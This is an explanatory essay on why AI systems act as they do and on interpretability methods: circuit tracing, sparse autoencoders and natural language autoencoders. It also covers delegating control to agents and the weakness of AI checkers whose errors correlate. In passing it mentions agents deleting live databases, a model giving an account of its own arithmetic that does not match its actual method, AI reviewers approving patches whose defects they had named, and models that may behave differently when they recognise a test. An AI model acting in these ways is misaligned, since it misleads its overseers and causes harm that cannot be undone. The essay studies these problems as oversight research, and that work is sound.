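# Knowing why an AI system acts, seeing how it works, and handing it control

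## What it means to know why a system acted and to see how it works

Most AI systems in everyday use, from chatbots to coding assistants, are neural networks. Their behavior depends on billions of numbers set by an automatic training process, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. The people who build or use such a system can often give some reason for what it did, but they can seldom trace the computation behind it. Companies and governments now let these systems run, write or check other systems, and critics object that people are handing over control to systems they cannot look inside. Some researchers expect better tools to make this possible, while others argue that nothing can, even in principle. Some people hold that accountability never depended on inspecting a mechanism, since nobody inspects the brain of a minister or a surgeon. Others would give control only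 to systems that people can inspect.

All of these positions depend on the difference between knowing why a system acted and seeing how it works. A two-digit sum is a convenient first example because researchers have studied both for it.

### A sum done one way and explained another

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and predicts the next word or part of a word. Training sets some of the numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The network computes other numbers, called activations, as it processes each input, so they change with the prompt. Researchers who study the inside of a model look mainly for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can recognize, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9".

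In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the steps that led to the correct answer, 95. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation and tracks which of the approximation's features influence which others.

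The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum. A feature that the researchers labeled "add something near 57" fed into another that responds when a number near 36 is added to one near 60, and this fed into a feature for a sum near 92. No feature on this path identifies the sum as exactly 95. The other path computed only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 fed into one that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, which pushed the model toward a sum ending in 5. This part works like a lookup table because the model has memorized the one-digit sums, much as schoolchildren do.

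The two paths together are enough to determine the answer. Numbers ending in 5 lie ten apart, so the estimate only needs to be within five of the right answer. An estimate of 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85, so the answer is 95. The tens digit comes from the estimate, and no step on the traced paths carries a one.

The researchers then had the model answer the same question in one word and asked it to explain briefly how it had got there. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They traced the one-word answer too and found that it involved the same features as before. The model had correctly described the method taught in school but, as far as the researchers could trace, had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written,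 but it learned to do sums by having its weights adjusted until it produced the right numbers, so its explanations need not match its methods.

The trace describes the readable approximation, and the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the real network, which they test by changing something in that network and watching what happens. One such test supports the last-digit path well. The feature that pairs 6 with 9 is also active on academic citations, including one to the journal *Polymer*, where the publication year, 1995, is the volume number, 36, plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced that feature with one that pairs 9 with 9, the predicted year became 1998, as the lookup table implies. The evidence for the picture as a whole is weaker. The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried,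 and the cases they published are the successes.

Other models may also add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models of various sizes have separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and that interfering with one group could change a single digit of the answer. This fits the last-digit path in Claude, but fits the rough estimate less well. A user who saw only correct sums would have no way to notice such a difference.

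### Four answers to "why?"

Someone who asks why the model answered 95 might want any of these:

- what in the input mattered: the prompt contained 36 and 59, and with 60 in place of 59 the answer would have been 96;
- a reason: the user wanted the sum, and the model was trying to supply it;
- a training explanation, in terms of the data and rewards that shaped the model: it learned from text containing a great deal of arithmetic, and training favored weights that predicted the results correctly;
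- the mechanism: an estimate of size and a lookup of the last digit, combined.

A person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Anyone who can chat with a model can find out what in the input mattered by changing it and comparing the replies. Finding a reason takes even less work. Someone who knows only that the model tries to answer sums correctly can predict its replies to new sums without knowing how it carries digits.

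Training explanations can also stand alone. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and which gave the model a written instruction, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". This showed which part of the input mattered. The company then compared outputs from training that mentioned the creatures with outputs on the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy instruction, probably because later training reused text the models had generated.

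OpenAI has the weights of these models, but its account doesn't identify a feature or circuit that makes them mention goblins. OpenAI didn't need to find one to remove the reward and filter the training data. The evidence for the reward's role is stronger than the evidence that the habit spread, which OpenAI inferred from mention rates that rose together with and without the Nerdy instruction. The model's reason may well have been that it was trying to be playful, but that explanation would not have led anyone to the reward.

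A training explanation can come before the behavior it explains. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that because language models learn by predicting text, they should do better when the correct answer is a common string of words or digits, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. As predicted, when GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. A reason explanation would not have predicted this gap, because a system that is trying to count correctly should try just as hard when the answer is 29.

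Researchers can see a mechanism without knowing what it is for or how it arose. Lindsey and colleagues saw their 6-and-9 feature activate on tables of astronomical measurements and on citations before they had worked out what in those texts called for addition. They left to future research how the model recognizes that a citation calls for a sum, and they did not identify the training texts that gave rise to the feature.

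### Older versions of the distinction

Cognitive scientists faced this problem in explaining minds long before language models existed. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level what representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level how physical parts carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples, which Ku and colleagues retell, was the cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier enters the items, and expectations like this identify the problem as arithmetic without any need to examine the machine's workings. In the case of 36 + 59, the model's account of itself and the researchers' account agree at the computational level, since both describe addition, but they differ at the algorithmic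 level because only the model's account includes carrying the one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar distinction between ways of predicting what a machine will do. One can work from its physics, from its design, or from what Dennett called the intentional stance, in which one treats the machine as an agent with beliefs and goals and works out what such an agent would sensibly do. A chess player takes this stance when she assumes that her computer opponent wants to win and will see the threat to its queen. For Dennett, its predictions justify the stance, whatever the machinery is, and where they fail one goes back to the design or the physics. Explaining an AI system's behavior by its reasons means taking the intentional stance. This works for the sum but fails for the 29 letters, where McCoy and colleagues got further by asking how the system came to be built as it was.

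Neither scheme makes it clear what a mechanism is. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use a definition from philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organized so that they produce some phenomenon. They add that mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is one step in a brain circuit and is itself produced by ion channels opening and closing. Neither description is more truly the mechanism than the other, and which one a researcher needs depends on the purpose. The same applies when someone asks to see how an AI system works. An engineer who wants to correct wrong sums could use the two-path description, while someone who wants to know whether a model deceives its users would need a description in quite different terms.

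Williams and colleagues also resist a sharp divide between studying behavior and studying mechanism, because patterns of error are evidence about the steps inside a system. The sum 36 + 59 illustrates their point. A person who forgets the carry writes 85, while a system whose estimate goes astray might write 85 or 105. A run of answers that were ten too high would therefore count against the explanation that the system carries. Such evidence narrows down the possible mechanisms, but it doesn't trace the steps of any of them.

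### Having the numbers and understanding them

Much of the argument over whether anyone can look inside an AI system confuses lack of access with lack of understanding. People who can only exchange text with a model lack access, but whoever holds the weights can run the model on any prompt and record every activation, layer by layer. In that sense nothing in Claude is hidden from Anthropic. Henry (2026), an independent researcher, makes this point in the blog essay *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, in response to a lecturer who had called AI systems black boxes. Henry considers incomplete understanding ordinary for a young science and compares it to the study of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. The comparison is fair but not altogether reassuring, since that argument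 has lasted four decades and a language model has billions of weights.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". At the time, the company's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of some tens of words, and even then they captured only a fraction of the computation. Tools have changed since, but Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an October entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still reports that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give certain outputs for a given input. The phrase "no means of looking inside" is therefore false of developers if it refers to access, but largely true if it means that they cannot take an arbitrary act of the system and name the steps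 that produced it.

Most other people can't even access a model's internals. As Ku and colleagues note, the companies behind many leading systems do not release the weights or training data, so outsiders can study only how those systems behave. Models with published weights are the exception. A hospital that rents a closed model over the internet is in the same position as Henry's black-box user, even if its decisions depend heavily on the model's output.

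Such a user may be able to read a chain of thought, the written reasoning that many newer models produce before they answer. Unlike the reply about carrying the one, which came after the answer, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because a model takes its own earlier words as input when it produces later ones. If the model writes down that it carries a one, that text can affect the tens digit. Whether the written steps influenced the answer in a particular case has to be tested, and Anthropic has found examples where they did and examples where they did not. A chain of thought is still part of the model's output, so reading it is different from reading the activations.

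In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, distinguishes three causes of opacity. Companies and states keep some systems secret on purpose. Most people lack the technical skill to read code or follow the statistics. And machine learning optimizes over a very large number of variables at once, in a way that does not match the scale or style of human reasoning. Disclosure can remove secrecy, and training or hired experts can make up for missing skill, but the mismatch remains even for a skilled person who can see every number in the model. The same model can therefore be opaque to a customer for all three reasons and to its developer only because of the mismatch. Anthropic's researchers had both access and skill when they set out to learn how their own model added two numbers, and they still had to build special tools.

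### What accountability requires

Opacity is a relation between a system and a person who tries to follow it, while accountability is a relation between an actor and somebody to whom the actor must answer. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency, since open records may give a forum what it needs but do not ensure that any particular body examines them.

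By this definition, a company that published a model's weights would be transparent but not accountable to anyone. A company that had to justify its model's conduct in court, under threat of a fine, would be accountable even if nobody ever traced a circuit inside the model. The model's reply about carrying the one meets almost none of the conditions, because the model was under no obligation and had nothing to lose.

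In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) try to bring the model back into the accountability relation. They propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor", since it is not a legal person, and its stated rationales as the account that a forum examines. Citing Bovens, they argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not internal processes it cannot observe. After they trained three models on examples that break ordinary norms of fairness, the models' justifications shifted from safety toward self-interest. This shows that stated rationales carry information about training, but not that they accurately describe what produced the choice.

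Bovens's definition also poses a problem for this proposal, because it requires the forum to be able to question whether the information it receives is adequate. To do that, the forum needs something to compare the account with. A forum that had only the model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would have found nothing wrong. This does little harm with a sum, since anyone can check the answer. But if a model refuses a loan or deletes a file and then gives an equally fluent explanation, the forum needs evidence from another source.

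## Where AI systems already run or check other systems, and why critics object

By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Much of this work comes from agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps with little human input. A coding agent, for example, opens files, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Agents are now also used outside software companies. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes agents deleting databases in live computer systems, advising patients in clinics and producing documents in legal offices. Their mistakes in these settings often cannot be undone.

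### How much an agent can do alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it works unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

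The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20, 2026 that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

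The rate of growth is better established than any single figure. Cotra notes that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

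A horizon is also of little use for predicting which tasks a model will fail. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gave it a new task of that length would not know which group it fell into.

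METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, since they come with full instructions and a program can usually score the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also do worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were clearly below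 it.

Companies now delegate AI research itself to AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Readers can check little of the basis for this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Burrell would count this as opacity through secrecy, which better tools for tracing circuits would not reduce.

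People also use AI to check the work of AI. When METR measures time horizons, language models and other checks flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and human reviewers then examine those runs. *The End of Code Review*, a paper from June 2026, goes further and argues that agents should replace human inspection of code. After the July 2026 breach at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had left so much evidence that outside investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", as quoted in *Behind the Curtain*, a column by VandeHei and Allen (2026) for the news site Axios.

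### Targeting in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike.

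Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone looked at the school, but it does make Amodei's assurance hard to assess. A human who makes the final decision may have spent an hour or a few seconds on it, with or without a recent photograph.

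The accounts of the cause differ mostly on facts that ordinary records could settle, such as how old the intelligence was, who received the warnings, what Maven displayed and whether anybody checked it. Tracing circuits inside Claude would settle none of these, though it might matter later if the records showed that the model had proposed the target. Amodei lacked information about how a customer had used his company's product, which is a much more basic gap than not understanding how the product works. The case gives critics a strong example of a grave act for which nobody has yet publicly answered, but much less support for the claim that opaque mechanisms are the reason.

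### The critics' argument

The objection to all this delegation can be set out in four steps:

1. Control is passing to systems whose mechanisms no one can follow.
2. Testing covers only the situations tested.
3. Whoever cannot explain an act cannot fully answer for it or prevent its repetition.
4. So delegation outruns accountability.

Few critics state the whole argument, and those who come close emphasize different steps. VandeHei and Allen come closest to stating the first step. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told them that developers are "sort of growing" a model's behavior more than designing it. They also quote Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's safety methods. Hubinger wrote that auditing models for bad goals is "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up will take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.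 Both researchers describe present methods, and Hubinger expects better ones to help. The columnists go further and conclude that companies cannot fully control their AI because they do not fully understand it.

In *Expert Comment* ("Flying blind into the AI age"), published by Oxford University, Osborne and Barez (2026) write that we urgently need better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. This is a form of the second step, and a milder objection, since better measurement need not involve tracing mechanisms. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test". If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, even a test that closely resembles real use may not show what the model will do in real use.

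Medsker and Virmani reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They describe an "accountability vacuum," in which an AI system's capacity to act outpaces the means of attributing responsibility and repairing harm. They give three causes: no single person or company controls every link in the chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law assumes human decisions made one after another. None of these causes depends on how the system works being hidden. Medsker and Virmani even warn that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from facts that anyone could establish. If an agent deletes a company's database, for example, somebody gave it permission to delete things and somebody approved its use.

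Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, also disputes that the incidents of 2026 show machines pursuing aims of their own. On this view, a language model continues a plot that others began. It cannot step back and judge whether the plan still makes sense, so it cannot take responsibility for the plan. Archer's diagnosis is contestable, but if it is right, only people can take the responsibility that the critics find missing.

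How much of the argument holds depends on the evidence about each step. The first step depends on the words "no one". Anthropic's researchers followed part of how their model added 36 and 59, so the claim can't be true of every computation. Whether it will remain true of the acts that matter depends partly on interpretability research and partly on whether full inspection is possible in principle, which some philosophers deny.

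The second step is true of anything people test, including bridges and drugs. Engineers accept a load test because they have good reason to think a bridge will behave tomorrow as it did today. That reasoning is weaker for AI models, as GPT-5's scattered successes suggest, and would be weaker still for a model that can tell when it is being tested. Investigators' findings after the incidents of 2026 will help show how often important failures fall outside what developers had tested.

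The third step makes two claims, and the one about prevention is false as a general rule. OpenAI traced its models' tendency to mention goblins to a reward and removed that reward, without identifying any circuit. The claim may still hold for a hospital that only rents the model and cannot retrain it. The other claim, about answering for an act, depends on what a court, regulator or parliament may reasonably demand. A minister who has to answer for a department's decision can at least produce the department's files.

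### When one model checks another

An obvious reply to the critics is to let one AI system check another. A second model could read everything that thousands of agents write, which no human could do. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 tasks. If a checker misses 10% of them, 1 wrong result remains. But suppose both models learned from much the same material, so what misled the agent often misleads the checker too, and the checker misses 60% of the agent's errors. Then 6 wrong results remain. The final error rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate *on that agent's errors*. A vendor could therefore honestly advertise a 10% miss rate, measured on mistakes from many sources, even if the checker misses 60% of the errors made by the buyer's agent.

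This would happen if the checker shared the blind spot behind five in every nine of the agent's errors and caught 90% of the rest. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot would then reduce the total only from 6 wrong results in 1,000 to about 5.6, because almost all the remaining errors would come from that blind spot. By comparison, two checkers that each missed 10% of errors independently would leave 1 wrong result in 10,000.

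In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

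Unlike the 60% in the worked example, this 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. A checker that gets the question right will normally catch the agent's error. If a checker compared the agent's answers with its own, and were wrong on half of the questions that the agent got wrong, a 60% agreement rate would make it miss 30% of the errors. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges in this way. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They also underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong.

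Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models used as judges favor models that resemble them. Simple agreement is a poor measure of resemblance, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are independent. Goel and colleagues therefore count only agreement beyond what the two accuracies would produce by chance. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would, and a higher score means their mistakes are more alike.

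They then had nine judge models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, the large version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate than the small Qwen model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

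Both studies also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this across 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. The trend is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on AI checkers, because people will want them most when models' errors become too hard for humans to find. Goel and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and they showed that similarity correlates with lenient marking but not that one causes the other.

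Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, then divided the number of judges, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*, where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

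All nine models in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, and people's errors on them are also correlated, though less strongly than the models'. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

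Other studies also found that panels of models are worth only a few independent votes, but they disagree about whether mixing models from different suppliers helps. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model forecast events about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters would. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt, and estimated that the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another prompt within the same family. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed its best member. However, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models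 from different companies had more correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Adding a different kind of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized decision models tended to misgrade the same items.

The evidence from software is more mixed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a new version of an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Five coding agents, running 23 models between them, produced 48 programs, and many of these failed together. Yet a model can find many of its own mistakes if asked to look. *Broken by Default* (2026) collected 89 pieces of AI-written code that it had mathematically proved to be vulnerable, and had each model review its own. The models missed 19 of the 89,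 or 21%. At that rate, the agent in the worked example would leave about 2 errors in 1,000. A checker would probably miss more in practice, because these models were told to look for security flaws and every piece of code contained one.

An AI checker can also identify a defect and approve the work anyway. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong software patches. Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5, at its high-effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. The reviewer may have judged that the task didn't require the behavior that the patch got wrong. A manager who saw only the approvals would have missed the defects named in the reviews. Rejections were more useful because 216 of 232 included a demonstration, such as a specific input and the wrong output it produced. Anyone can rerun such a demonstration without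 trusting either model, so it still counts as evidence when both models tend to miss the same errors.

These researchers could measure how often a checker failed without seeing inside a model, but they needed correct answers from another source, such as an answer key, a human majority or a mathematical proof. A company can do the same for code by planting known errors and counting how many the checker catches, though the result covers only the kinds of error planted. For decisions such as choosing a research direction or a wartime target, there may be no correct answer to compare with until long afterwards, and before then nobody can tell whether the checker's miss rate is closer to 10% or 60%.

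## The case that research can make these systems inspectable

When a task has no known correct answer, a reviewer who sees only a model's output has little to check it against. Evidence from inside the model would help, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to supply it by identifying a network's internal parts and how they interact to produce its behavior. The best-known public case for this work is an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

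In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but he thinks research can fix it. His main reason for urgency is deception, since asking a deceptive model whether it deceives people won't give a reliable answer. Developers also discover jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, only by trying them. If they could see what knowledge a model contains and what triggers it, they might block whole classes of jailbreak at once.

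Amodei's long-run aim is an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic set a nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei acknowledges his commercial interest in this work, since Anthropic hoped to gain an advantage in industries that pay a premium for explanations.

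Anthropic had not reached the 2027 goal by early December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that tools that turn a model's internal activity into text now underlie monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The deadline for the longer forecast is still years away, and the methods developed so far give some idea of how likely it is to come true.

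### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Early interpretability researchers studied image models and found single neurons that responded to recognizable things, such as wheels or cars. They could also see how the neurons connected. For example, the car neuron responded to wheels in the lower part of a car. Language models were disappointing because most of their neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated words and ideas.

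Amodei and his colleagues put this down to superposition. On this account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. Suppose a network had only two neurons and three concepts, with these patterns:

- "Texas": (1, 0)
- "poetry": (0, 1)
- "rabbit": (0.6, 0.8)

If a passage about rabbits activated the third pattern at strength 5, the neurons would take the values (3, 4). Someone who watched only the first neuron would see it respond to both Texas and rabbits, and might conclude that it had no clear meaning. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they can hold a vast number of patterns that barely overlap. This works as long as few concepts are active at once.

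A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the patterns from a large collection of recorded activations. It approximates each activation *h* as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a learned direction, meaning a pattern like the three above, and each *f* is a number, zero or greater, for how strongly that feature is active. The fixed offset *b* is the same for every input, and *n* is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes the strengths, to minimize

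L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose weight λ the researcher chooses. In the example, with *b* at zero, two descriptions reproduce (3, 4) exactly, either "rabbit" at 5 or "Texas" at 3 plus "poetry" at 4. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so the autoencoder selects "rabbit". A heavier penalty distorts the result. With λ at 1, "rabbit" at 4.5 gives the lowest total, because it adds an error of 0.25 but reduces the penalty by 0.5.

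Choosing "rabbit" means assuming that the sparser description is the true one. A passage about Texan poetry could have set the neurons to the same (3, 4), and the autoencoder would have described it as being about rabbits. Collisions this exact should be much rarer with thousands of neurons, but the training objective has no term for what the network does next with the pattern.

The method produced features that people could recognize. Anthropic found over 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to help label them. One feature corresponded to "genres of music that express discontent". When researchers artificially strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so at least some features influence behavior. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts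 or more, in which case the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cover at most about 3% of its concepts.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features shows what a network represents at some point, but not how one step leads to the next. Attribution graphs, the method behind the trace of 36 + 59, are meant to show the steps. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might have memorized the answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

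The researchers first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to predict the output of each layer of neurons from its input, using sparse features as an intermediate step. They replace the neurons with it to make a substitute model. The substitute makes mistakes, so for each prompt they add correction terms that restore the original network's exact values. They also hold the model's attention pattern fixed, which determines how much it draws on each earlier word.

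With those things fixed, the influences on a feature add up. Each earlier feature contributes its own strength multiplied by the weight of its connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Texas" has strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2. If a feature for "name a capital" contributes 1.5 and the correction terms contribute 0.5, the total input is 4, and half of it comes from "Texas". The researchers compute these contributions throughout the substitute, discard the small ones and draw the rest as a graph.

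Researchers then test the graph on the original network. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, since replacing features that merely accompanied the answer would be unlikely to change it to California's capital.

The method worked well on only about a quarter of prompts, partly because of the simplifications that make the graph readable. Because attention is held fixed, the graph cannot show why the model drew on "Dallas". Influence that passes through a correction term has no readable label. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but when he wrote, researchers had found only a small number, mostly by hand.

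### Natural language autoencoders

Features and graphs still need an expert to interpret them. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that produces ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, takes a single activation from the target and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.

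Since nobody knows what an activation encodes, the researchers cannot check whether the paragraphs are right, so they score the reconstruction instead. If *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbalizer's text and *R*(*z*) is the activation rebuilt from that text, training minimizes the average of ‖h − R(z)‖². The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

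The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the reconstruction had an error of 0.15 and guessing the average had an error of 0.5, the score would be 0.7. Their finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

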